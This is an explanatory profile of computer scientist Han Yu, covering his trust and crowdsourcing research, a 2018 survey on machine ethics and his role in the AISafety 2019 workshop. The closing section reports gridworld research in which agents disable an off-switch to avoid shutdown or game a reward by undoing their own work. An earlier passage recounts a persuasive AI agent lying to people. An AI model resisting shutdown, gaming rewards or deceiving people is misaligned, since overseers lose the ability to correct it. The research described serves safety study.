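# Han Yu: career, research and views of the Nanyang Technological University computer scientist

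## Who is Han Yu, and how did his career develop?

Han Yu (于涵) is a computer scientist in Singapore and a tenured associate professor in the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). He studies trustworthy AI, a term he uses for systems that are fair, interpretable and robust, and that preserve privacy. Most of his current work concerns federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that stays with its owners. Readers who follow AI safety are more likely to have seen his name on a 2018 survey of technical ways to make AI systems act ethically, or among the chairs of a 2019 workshop on AI safety. Yu says he has published over 350 papers. Other researchers share his name, so the affiliation and co-authors help confirm whether a particular paper is his.

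Before turning to these subjects, he studied how a program or a person should decide whom to rely on when the only evidence is a record of past behaviour.

### Training and posts

Yu began his career at Hewlett-Packard in Singapore as an embedded software engineer, writing programs that run inside devices. He then moved to NTU for a doctorate, which he completed in 2014, with a Singapore Millennium Foundation scholarship from 2008 to 2012. His thesis, *Situation-aware trust management in multi-agent systems* (Yu, 2014), is about systems in which programs, people or both act on their own decisions and affect one another. It addresses how to deal with biased testimony from third parties and how to assign tasks without wasting the capacity of reliable agents. The library record lists Cyril Leung, an electrical engineer at the University of British Columbia (UBC), alongside Yu.

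From 2015 to 2018 he held a Lee Kuan Yew Post-Doctoral Fellowship at LILY, a centre for research on active ageing that NTU runs jointly with UBC. On *Han Yu's Homepage*, he lists practical work there such as the launch of a table-tennis game kiosk at a community club in 2015 and a mass workshop on mobile phones for senior citizens in 2017. His main research interest then was crowdsourcing, where a client splits work among a large pool of people online. According to a profile on the data-sharing site Synapse, the aim was to make a crowd produce more than the sum of its members while allowing each of them some "productive laziness". In 2017 and 2018 he was also a visiting scholar in the computer science department of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, hosted by Qiang Yang.

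NTU made him a Nanyang Assistant Professor in 2018, in the School of Computer Science and Engineering, which later became part of the present College. He held the post until 2024. His topics changed quickly after the appointment. He spoke on ethical AI at a major conference in July 2018 and on federated learning in Shenzhen the following March. In 2021, according to AI Singapore's *AI models that protect your privacy*, he co-founded NTU's Trustworthy Federated Ubiquitous Learning laboratory with Liu Yang, its lead investigator. In 2024 Yu still listed his older interest, "ethical crowd-computing", as a focus alongside federated learning, but his current biography mentions only federated learning.

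Yu wrote his early papers with a small group of senior colleagues. Chunyan Miao, who leads LILY, co-wrote all four of the papers discussed below. She works on AI for healthy ageing, and NTU (2025) reports that nine community centres use a care platform for people at risk of cognitive decline that she developed with Leung and a Singapore geriatrician. Leung worked with Yu on two surveys of trust and a 2016 crowdsourcing paper. Zhiqi Shen, also at NTU, co-wrote both surveys. Victor Lesser, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked on the second survey and the crowdsourcing work, and Yang co-wrote the 2016 paper.

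### Deciding whom to trust

The first survey, *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Management Systems in Wireless Communications* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2010), appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* and reviewed methods by which devices on a network can judge whether to trust one another. Yu returned to this setting in his thesis, where groups of radio nodes report which frequencies are free and some of the reports may be wrong. His solution was a program that learns from outcomes how much weight to give each witness and how much to give first-hand experience, so that nobody has to set the weights by hand.

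The second survey, *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (2013), appeared in *IEEE Access* and is broader and more useful to a newcomer. Yu, Shen and colleagues sorted a decade of research by the evidence it used: direct experience, the testimony of others, social relationships, or certificates from an organisation. They found that most of the effort had gone into estimating reliability accurately, and much less into how to use the estimates.

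A reputation model is a rule that turns records of past behaviour into an estimate of how reliable someone will be. The one that Yu built on, the Beta Reputation System, fits on a line:

reputation = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A worker with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. The formula adds 1 to the number of good outcomes and 2 to the total to allow for ignorance. A newcomer with no record therefore starts at 1/2, and a single success raises the score only to 2/3. The correction has little effect on a longer record. A worker with 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones scores about 0.79, close to the raw rate of 0.8.

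Yu and colleagues added deadlines to this rule, so that a correct result counts as a bad outcome if it arrives too late. This exposed a problem with most earlier models, which were built on the assumption that a provider can serve any number of requests at once without getting worse. That may be reasonable for a video on a website, but it is false for a person. Suppose the worker above becomes popular, and four of the eight good results now arrive late. The record becomes four good and six bad, and the score drops to 5/12, about 0.42, even though the worker's skill hasn't changed.

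They simulated 1,000 customers and 200 providers over 500 time steps. Half the providers gave correct results 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each provider could serve ten requests per step, and each request expired after three steps. Customers went to the most reputable provider they knew, except that 15% of the time they tried one at random. The good providers' reputations rose, attracted a rush of requests, collapsed because of the delays, and then rose again. Their reputations averaged about 0.53, against a true reliability of 0.9. The 100 good providers could together serve 1,000 requests per step, exactly enough for all the customers, but customers wasted this capacity by crowding onto the providers with the highest reputations.

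Regularly clearing out expired requests and telling the customers made the providers' problem worse. The average fell to 0.43 because complaints arrived sooner. Yu's thesis offers two better remedies: a central broker that spreads requests among reputable providers, and a method that lets each provider work out which requests to accept without a broker.

### Herding in crowdsourcing

The same pile-up on a crowdsourcing site is called herding. Requests concentrate on a few reputable workers, who cannot keep up, while others sit idle. In *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2016) studied networks in which a worker can pass a task on to someone else. They designed RTS-P, a software assistant that advises each worker on whether to take new work, how much existing work to pass on, and what to charge. It needs only local information, so no central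 manager has to see the whole network.

The core of the method is its rule for passing work on. The assistant tracks a worker's backlog and a counter that grows while tasks sit unfinished. It multiplies the worker's eagerness to work by the average price that trusted contacts charge. If the backlog plus the counter exceeds that product, the assistant tries to pass on everything the worker cannot finish in the current step. For example, an eagerness of 10 and an average price of 3 give a threshold of 30, so a backlog of 20 and a counter of 15 would trigger the rule. The task can go only to a contact whose reputation clears a minimum and whose price would not make the original worker lose money.

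The pricing rule is harder to defend. Yu and colleagues set the price at backlog / (2 × eagerness × reputation), or at the worker's minimum price if that is higher. They derive this formula by setting the slope of an expression for income minus a backlog penalty to zero. But the expression is U-shaped in price, so the formula minimises it instead of maximising it. The assistant also accepts work only if price × reputation × eagerness exceeds the backlog, and at the formula's price that product is half the backlog. Under the printed rules, a worker therefore takes new tasks only at the minimum price. The gains in the simulations probably come from refusing work and passing it on, with the pricing formula contributing little.

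For the test they took a network of 10,476 users from Epinions, a product-review site where people mark which reviewers they trust, and treated each user as a simulated worker. The trust links and the workers' reliability came from the data, while the working speeds and the tasks were invented. Total workload ran from 5% to 100% of what the network could handle, with 10,000 time steps at each level. They compared RTS-P with four methods:

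- an equal split of the tasks
- selection by reputation
- reputation adjusted for current workload
- DRAFT, the brokerless method from Yu's thesis

RTS-P kept the share of tasks with wrong results below 7% and let far fewer tasks expire than any other method, though with slightly lower quality. Its simulated workers earned at least 14.9% more on average than those using DRAFT, the next best method. As the workload neared full capacity, workers using the other three methods earned only around 70% as much as those using RTS-P.

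These are good results, though the comparison was a little uneven because none of the four competing methods let workers pass tasks on. The experiment mostly shows that sub-delegation helps when people are busy. It provides little evidence about whether this particular rule is the right one.

A year later the group tried a simpler idea and, unusually for the field, tested it against people. (The 2013 survey had found that over 80% of the trust papers at three leading conferences relied on simulation.) Yu, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Management for Improving Collective Productivity in Crowdsourcing*, gave every worker a desirability score:

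desirability = motivation × reputation − tasks waiting

The system ranks workers by this score and assigns tasks from the highest score down, skipping anyone at zero or below. For example, a worker with a motivation of 10, a reputation of 0.9 and eight tasks waiting scores 1. Another with the same motivation, a reputation of 0.6 and two tasks waiting scores 4, so the next task goes to the less reputable worker. Giving more weight to motivation and reputation brings the expected quality closer to that of an ideal planner with perfect foresight, but it also lets longer queues build up. The paper proves bounds on both effects.

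Simulations again came first, and the method's success rate was 10.2% higher than that of the best of four rivals. Then, between 2014 and 2016, 1,144 people in Singapore and China played a management game in which they assigned tasks to ten virtual workers while the algorithm managed an identical team. The algorithm beat the human player in 68% of 9,043 sessions, and in 83% of those with a medium workload, which the paper treats as typical of real platforms. When there was more work than the team could do, people won more of the sessions, although average scores were about level. Players who balanced reputation against workload, roughly as the algorithm does, were the hardest to beat. They outperformed it in both overload levels and in the harder of the two high-workload levels, where the best workers were also the slowest.

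I̶n̶ ̶a̶l̶l̶ ̶o̶f̶ ̶t̶h̶i̶s̶

 the workers were virtual. Real ones may ignore the advice, and Yu and colleagues left the effect of that to future research.

### Honours and offices

The most informative of Yu's many honours are probably the Innovative Application awards from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), because they go to systems that people have put to use. He lists fourteen between 2018 and 2025. Going by their titles, six are for online shopping, including search ranking and product descriptions, and four are for federated learning, including a system for estimating gas usage. The other four cover government services, electric power, social insurance and medical quality control. Because the awards are for team projects, they are better evidence that his collaborations produce working systems than of what he contributed to each.

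Yu received a merit award for scientific and technological development in the 2022 Ten Outstanding Young Persons of Singapore awards, which Junior Chamber International gives to people under 40 in many fields. NTU's *NAP Yu Han Conferred the JCI Ten Outstanding Young Persons* (2023) cites his research on trust in federated learning, his work with industry, and his help for people in need during the COVID-19 pandemic.

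His standing among colleagues is clearer from his membership grades and offices. He became a Senior Member of the engineering society IEEE in 2022, and in 2023 a Senior Member of AAAI and a Distinguished Member of the China Computer Federation. IJCAI, which runs one of the field's oldest international conferences, lists him as its Sponsorship Officer General since 2023. He has also been vice chair of the standards committee of IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society since 2024. He is an associate editor of an IEEE journal on neural networks, and he served as an area chair, overseeing the review of submissions, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025.

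Automated citation rankings deserve the least weight. They count how often other papers cite a researcher, which depends heavily on the size and popularity of the field, and they are a weak guide to the quality of the work. In the 2025 edition of the "World's Top 2% Scientists" list, compiled at Stanford University, Yu ranked 43,188th of 236,313 for a single year and 217,520th of 230,333 over his whole career. The gap suggests that most of his citations are recent, which would fit his move into federated learning. The ranking site ScholarGPS placed him fourth in that field in 2026.

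## How did he propose to build ethics into AI?

After early work on how an agent should decide whom to rely on, Yu turned to ethics with his senior colleagues. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) is a seven-page survey of technical methods for making AI systems act ethically. It organises other people's methods and proposes no system of its own.

Yu and colleagues wrote it because earlier reviews mostly covered the psychological, social and legal sides of the subject. The latest technical review dated from 2006 and dealt only with systems that decide alone. They began with three kinds of ethics:

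- A consequentialist agent weighs the consequences of each choice and picks the one with the most moral outcome.
- A deontological agent respects the obligations, duties and rights that apply to the situation.
- A virtue-ethics agent acts and thinks according to moral values such as bravery or justice.

These definitions work well enough for sorting methods, but the accompanying comments are less convincing. Yu and colleagues equate acting from duty with following established social norms, and say a virtuous agent should want others to see it favourably. Many philosophers would reject both ideas, because some norms are unjust and someone who is brave only to win admiration isn't a model of virtue.

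They then divided the methods into four areas:

- Exploring ethical dilemmas: tools for finding out what people think an AI system should do in hard cases.
- Individual ethical decision frameworks: general procedures by which one agent judges whether an action is morally acceptable.
- Collective ethical decision frameworks: procedures by which several agents, people or both reach an ethical decision together.
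- Ethics in human-AI interactions: ways to keep systems ethical when they try to influence people.

Eight of the twenty works in their table are individual frameworks, and they concluded that most of the research had gone into these.

### Exploring dilemmas

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps ethicists turn their verdicts on particular cases into a general rule. An ethicist describes two possible actions, scores each on the duties involved, and states which is better. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and looks for a rule that fits every case so far.

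Here is an invented example. A patient has refused treatment, and a care robot can either call the doctor or accept the refusal.

| | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the patient's refusal | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |

Suppose the ethicist prefers calling the doctor. The rule must then accept the difference (+2, −2) and reject its reverse, (−2, +2). Now add a case where the refusal is harmless. Both actions score 0 on preventing harm, the autonomy scores stay the same, and the ethicist prefers to accept the refusal. GenEth's procedure would learn that one action is preferable to another if either of these holds:

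- it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm
- it is no more than 1 point worse on either duty

The robot would call the doctor in the original case and accept the harmless refusal. But if calling the doctor were only 1 point better at preventing harm, each action would pass the test against the other, and the ethicist would have to supply another case. Anderson and Anderson get a rule of the same form from a driving example with the same numbers. They use clauses like these because they had shown earlier that adding up weighted duties can't capture how duties interact. A clause also lets people trace a decision back to the cases behind it.

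To test the rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. That figure is a little high because the program had learned from 60% of the questions, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The most disputed topic was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is close to the choice in the example above. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

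The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects moral judgments from the public instead of experts. Visitors see two possible outcomes for a malfunctioning self-driving car and choose the one they prefer. Their choices indicate how much weight they give to the number of lives, the law, and the age, sex or social standing of the victims.

Yu and colleagues report that people generally want self-driving cars to save more lives, but are less willing for their own car to sacrifice a passenger than for other people's cars to do so. They attribute these findings to the Moral Machine's three million participants. However, they cite a 2016 paper for the point about people's own cars, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was the first published work to use the website's data.

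Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a click on a website is weak evidence of what a person would really do. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) repeat this objection in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* and add that nothing ensures the choices are genuine. The worry is reasonable, although the paper Yu and colleagues cite for it, judging by its title, is about whether people have insight into their own abilities. It also isn't obvious that behaviour would be a better guide, since people often act worse than they think they should.

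### Methods for a single agent

Once people have given their verdicts, an agent needs a way to apply them to new situations. Yu and colleagues describe MoralDM, a 2008 program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues that does this in two ways. It applies fixed rules, including "protected values" that forbid an act whatever the result, and it compares a new dilemma with similar ones that people have already resolved. Searching every stored case gets slow as the collection grows, so a 2015 extension narrows the search by matching the structure of the cases.

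Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, broke the judgment into four steps. They later applied the model to agents that trade financial assets, so suppose an agent manages a fund whose owners object to weapons:

1. Awareness: the agent works out the state of the market and its goal, which is to make a profit.
2. Evaluation: it lists what it can do and what would serve the goal. Here it could buy shares in an arms maker or a solar company, and either should be profitable.
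3. Goodness: it checks these options against the owners' moral values and marks the arms purchase as immoral.
4. Rightness: it applies its ethical principles, in order of priority, to choose among the options.

One principle in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, 2016) is that an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. The agent therefore buys the solar shares. Separating goodness from rightness is useful because two agents can share the same values but disagree on what to do when those values conflict.

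An agent can use the same steps to judge other agents, whether it knows all, some or none of their beliefs and goals. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use these judgments to assess one another's ethical behaviour over time and decide how to cooperate. This resembles the reputation models in Yu's early work, with moral conduct in place of reliability. One weakness, Yu and colleagues point out, is that the 2016 procedure does not measure how far an action falls short of being good or right.

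Both of these methods need someone to write the moral rules down. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to avoid this by learning from human behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ethics shaping adds a second term:

reward = task reward + ethics reward

The ethics reward is positive for an ethical choice, negative for an unethical one, and zero when the choice has no ethical bearing. Data on how people act in the same setting determine which choices count as ethical. Wu and Lin tested this in three simulated tasks: fetching milk, avoiding things while driving, and rescuing people while driving. Their agents performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learners, and could make more of the positive ethical choices, such as saving people, than the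 human policies they had learned from.

The method assumes that most of the behaviour in the data is ethical. If most of the drivers speed, an agent could lose reward for keeping to the limit. The agent could also find a loophole in the reward, which Wu, Huang and Gong consider a major problem for reinforcement learning in general. Several later papers listed in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, use multi-objective methods, which treat ethics and the task as separate goals. This should make it easier to stop an agent from making up for an ethical lapse with good performance.

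Today's language models get their values in a broadly similar way. Developers typically write principles for a model to follow, then train it towards answers that people or other models judge to be better. In the survey's terms, this is an individual framework, closest to ethics shaping. The main difference is that the model learns from explicit judgments, so developers don't have to assume that ordinary behaviour is good.

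### Putting ethics to a vote

When people disagree about a dilemma, a designer has to decide whose view the machine should follow. Noothigattu and colleagues let everyone vote in advance. Their system has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. Learn from these how much weight each voter gives to features such as the number of victims and their ages.
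3. Combine the individual models into one, by averaging the weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The obvious difficulty is that different voting rules can produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues get round it with a property called swap-dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking with A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B switched. Suppose 100 voters rank three outcomes:

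| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B switched | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25 | B, A, C | 15 |
| A, C, B | 25 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 15 | C, B, A | 10 |

The left-hand number is larger in each row, so A swap-dominates B. By the same check, A also swap-dominates C. Swap-dominance is a much stronger condition than winning a majority, because A has to come out ahead in every pair of rankings.

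Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in the models they use, the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. They also prove that such an outcome at least ties for first place under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because voters moved it up. Most familiar rules meet these conditions. A car can therefore calculate one score for each outcome and pick the highest, without simulating an election.

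Yu and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this procedure results in the best possible outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that it selects what the voters would consider least catastrophic. They also reserve the vote for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

A vote also reproduces the voters' biases. The Moral Machine's data include the sex and age of the victims, so if voters favour one sex, the car's decisions will too. Conitzer (2017), a computer scientist who works on moral decision-making in AI, raises the more general concern that learning from human judgments gives at best human-level morality. He answers that a system might still do better than any one person, because the vote cancels out individual errors. But it only cancels out errors that differ from person to person, not a prejudice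 that most voters share. A better voting rule would not help much with such a prejudice either, although *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) examines which rules are most suitable on other grounds.

Averaging can also leave a minority with less than its share of influence, even if nobody is prejudiced. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population of two groups, each with its own set of weights, and counted how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. It does so less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. Their model represents each set of weights as an arrow and measures disagreement by the angle between the arrows. By their formulas, a 30% minority gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases when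 the arrows are at right angles, and in about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart.

Those figures depend on voters being honest. If each group can misreport its weights to pull the average its way, there may be no stable result, and if there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues discuss following one randomly chosen voter instead, which would give a 30% minority 30% of the disputes and give nobody a reason to lie. But it would also leave a life-and-death decision to one person's opinions, and they think it has serious shortcomings. In addition to voting, they recommend deliberation that gives disadvantaged groups an effective voice.

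### Dealings with people

The survey's last area covers systems that try to change what people do. Yu and colleagues suggest starting from the Belmont Report, a 1978 US report on research with human subjects. Under the three requirements they draw from it, a system should leave people free to make up their own minds, have benefits that outweigh its risks, and distribute both fairly. Yu had already proposed this for personalised online courses in 2017. The principles are sensible but hard to apply, and Yu and colleagues leave it to each system's designers to measure the benefits and risks.

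The survey describes a study by Oliviero Stock and colleagues that illustrates why such limits matter. Participants faced a version of the trolley problem in which they could save five people by pushing a bystander onto the track. Either a station master or a persuasive AI agent tried to talk them into it by appealing to emotion, giving utilitarian arguments, or lying. Participants had a strong negative attitude to the AI agent from the start. Arguments and lies both worked better than emotional appeals, and the results didn't vary significantly by sex or culture. A designer who cared only about effectiveness would therefore have some reason to build an AI that lies, but the Belmont requirement of autonomy would rule that out.

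Yu and colleagues acknowledged that much remained to be done. They wanted data on dilemmas from more cultures and better ways for agents to represent ethical preferences, and they commented briefly on AGI, regulation, explanation and people who exploit ethical machines. They also wanted engineers to learn more ethics, since consequentialism comes naturally to people trained in decision theory while duties and virtues are less familiar. That need remains, since some AI practitioners interviewed for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) still see AI tools as neutral and leave the ethical responsibility to the user.

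### Fairness in Design

Yu's later work in this area was aimed at the people who design AI systems. His doctoral student Jiehuang Zhang developed Fairness in Design, a card game and online tool that helps a team find fairness problems before it builds anything. *Fairness in Design* (Zhang, Shu and Yu, 2023) presents the method, and *Methodology and Tools For Designing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Zhang, 2023) describes it in full. Yu suggested the direction and edited the drafts, while Zhang and Ying Shu ran the user study.

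A session has six steps:

1. The team chooses a product and describes it in as much detail as possible.
2. It picks a card for the type of application, such as life-critical systems or home and entertainment.
3. Each member adopts the viewpoint of someone the product affects, including people who never use it themselves.
4. Each member draws a card with one of ten definitions of fairness, and can swap it if it doesn't apply.
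5. Each member writes down what could go right or wrong for that person under that definition.
6. The team shuffles the answers, reads them out anonymously, discusses them, and rates how much each definition matters for the product.

Suppose a team is designing a program that selects patients for extra care. One member takes the viewpoint of a patient's family and draws the card for demographic parity, which requires the program to select people from each group at the same rate. The member might write that this would protect a group that doctors have overlooked, but could deny care to a group that is sicker on average. Earlier card games also asked designers to imagine other people's viewpoints, but according to Zhang, they either weren't specific to AI ethics or assumed that players already knew the different definitions of fairness.

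Zhang and Shu tested the method on 24 researchers and engineers with AI experience, who rated their own abilities from 1 to 5 before and after using it. Beforehand, the participants ranked fairness third from last among their ethical priorities, with explainability and transparency at the top. Average ratings rose for all three abilities studied. The increase was statistically significant at the usual 95% level for spotting fairness concerns, but only at the 90% level for choosing a suitable definition of fairness and for seeing other people's viewpoints. After using the method, 14 participants agreed that they could make fairness decisions in their own projects, compared with 6 before.

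This is modest evidence that the cards make designers more confident. Zhang describes no comparison group, so a general discussion of fairness might have raised their confidence as much. He acknowledges that the sample was small and that self-reports may not match behaviour. The study measured participants' self-rated ability and didn't test whether they went on to design fairer systems. The paper on people's insight into their own abilities, which fitted awkwardly in the 2018 survey, would therefore be more relevant here.

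## What has he said about AI risk, and what was his part in early AI safety workshops?

Yu has published very little about the risks of advanced AI. His stated views are in a few passages of the 2018 survey, and they belong equally to his co-authors, Shen, Miao, Leung, Lesser and Yang.

### Views in the 2018 survey

Yu and colleagues wrote that public anxiety about AI tends to be an overreaction. They linked much of it to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities across most tasks. Many people, they noted, see a self-aware, superhuman AGI as an existential risk. They thought AGI was "still decades away", but that self-driving cars and other existing systems already needed ethical safeguards.

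They offer little support for the dismissive part of this. For the claim about overreaction, they cite a 2011 paper by Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime on why people perceive machines as moral agents. Mistaking machines for moral agents might explain a fear of machines that become conscious. But the usual arguments that AGI could be dangerous don't depend on self-awareness, because a capable system with a badly specified goal could do great harm without it.

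The forecast has no source. It runs from 2018 to 2038, so it could still turn out right, but it looks much less certain after eight years of rapid progress. Yu doesn't appear to have commented publicly on AGI or catastrophic risk since 2018, so it is unclear whether he still holds either view.

The six wanted a single global framework for regulating AI "as soon as possible", because self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and cryptocurrencies (which aren't AI) were already affecting societies. They cited a proposal by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for a global solution, but didn't say who would write or enforce the rules. They also thought societies might have to revise their social contracts to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and to keep updating the answer as law, culture and technology change.

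They endorsed a call by Goldsmith and Emanuelle Burton to make ethics part of the AI curriculum. They argued that studying duties would help engineers decide which rules should take priority, and that studying virtues would help them think about how AI changes social conditions.

Their advice on explanation is more practical. Deployed systems keep learning, so even the designers may not understand a later decision. The right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. An evacuation system, for example, might tell people only that the south stairs are blocked, but keep a full record for investigators. Too much detail can overwhelm someone who has to act quickly, and too little can undermine trust. But Yu and colleagues describe the short explanation as a way to persuade the user, and an explanation chosen to persuade may not be the one that best helps a person decide freely, which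 the survey elsewhere requires.

In their most memorable example, people take advantage of a machine's ethics. An "ethical" autonomous gun, "if there can be such a thing", would not shoot children, because they are non-combatants, and would not treat spray paint as a lethal weapon. A child could therefore paint over its sensors. Both rules are reasonable, but the gun fails because people know it will follow them.

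Yu and colleagues suggest using adversarial game theory, which studies how to act against opponents who anticipate one's choices. A common remedy, acting unpredictably, as when guards vary their patrols, wouldn't help here because it would mean the gun sometimes shoots a child. It would be better to protect the sensors or alert a human guard, and to accept that the gun will sometimes fail.

### AISafety 2019

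A year after the survey, Yu was one of eight organisers of AISafety 2019, a workshop in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019 alongside the IJCAI conference. The eight also edited *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). They included Freddy Lecue of the technology company Thales and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge sponsored the workshop. Yu was therefore working with people who took existential risk more seriously than the survey had.

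The organisers of AISafety argued in their call for papers that traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that fail once learning systems act in the physical world with growing autonomy. They asked how to build trustworthy software architectures, whether engineers should specify a "bounded morality" for their systems, and how a system's capability and generality affect its risk. They wanted to connect the safety of present-day AI with research on future systems, including AGI.

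They planned short paper pitches and a shared panel for the first day. They set aside the second day for the "AI Safety Landscape", with invited pitches on each dimension of the field and structured panel discussions.

For *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, dblp lists an invited talk, 13 papers in four sessions and seven posters. Most concern present-day uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and clinical trials. A smaller number concern longer-term issues, including a paper on modelling AGI safety frameworks and a poster on wireheading, where an AI system tampers with its own reward. Yu wrote none of them, and organising the workshop doesn't imply that he agreed with them.

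Even the call for papers is weak evidence of his views. Its list of topics is almost identical to that of SafeAI 2019, a workshop held in Honolulu that January. He did not help organise that workshop, but four of his fellow organisers did.

### Two papers on side effects

On the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett reviewed the literature on impact measures, which estimate how much an AI agent disrupts its surroundings. He named two of the workshop's papers as the most significant of the previous two years.

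Both papers are about side effects, the damage an agent does because its designers forgot to forbid it. A robot that earns its reward for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so the papers subtract a general penalty instead:

total reward = task reward − weight × disruption

The weight allows necessary damage. An agent can break eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette is large, but the reward for saving a few steps is too small to justify breaking a vase.

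In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), disruption means losing access to possible states of the world. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually somewhere in between if getting there takes time. The penalty compares the agent's present situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing:

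disruption = average over all states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0)

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and ignore travel time. Pushing a box along a wall puts 10 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1, while pushing it into a corner puts 60 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give any irreversible push the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent would have no reason to choose the less harmful push.

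The formula is still crude because it counts every state equally. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first vase makes half the combinations of whole and broken vases impossible to reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for the second vase and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent that has broken several has almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which might help.

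The choice of baseline matters just as much:

- Starting state: the agent pays for changes it didn't cause, so it tries to prevent them. In a test set in a sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
- A world where the agent never acted: an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
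- Doing nothing for one step: the agent compares each action with a pause at that moment. It pays for each effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing its work.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the options in three gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Relative reachability with the one-step baseline did well in all three. However, an agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those tests mostly show that a well-designed penalty needn't cause new problems. The third world is a better test of preventing damage, because the shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good. The score there rose from 0 to nearly 1. The researchers also tuned the penalty's weight in each world using a score that reflects the designer's true preferences. Real designers rarely have such a score, and if they did, they could use it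 as the reward.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured disruption by goals instead of states. Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue, and estimates how well it could achieve each one after a given action:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

The agent divides this by the total value after doing nothing and multiplies the result by a weight. Suppose the agent could score 10 on one goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, but only 4 on the first goal after breaking a machine. The loss of 6 divided by the total of 16 is 0.375. At the default weight of 0.67, breaking the machine reduces its reward by about 0.25.

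The reasoning is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to come with the ability to achieve others. A broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers would have specified with more thought. So the auxiliary goals don't have to be good ones. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

The agent is also penalized for gains in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from preventing its own shutdown. If engineers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain.

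Turner and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning agent and with relative reachability in five gridworlds:

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | *Conservative Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
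| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The comparison slightly favors Turner and colleagues' method. They tested relative reachability with the older never-acted baseline and a penalty on losses alone, but expected it to pass all five tests if it used their own design choices. Krakovna and colleagues had adopted the one-step baseline from them, and Turner and colleagues had built on an earlier version of relative reachability. The agent that passed every test also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch.

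To pass the off-switch test, an AI had to let the engineers end the task before it was finished. This is in some tension with the survey's spray-paint example, in which Yu and colleagues wanted AI to preserve its objectives when people interfere. A practical system would have to do both, so it would need some way to distinguish its owner from a saboteur.

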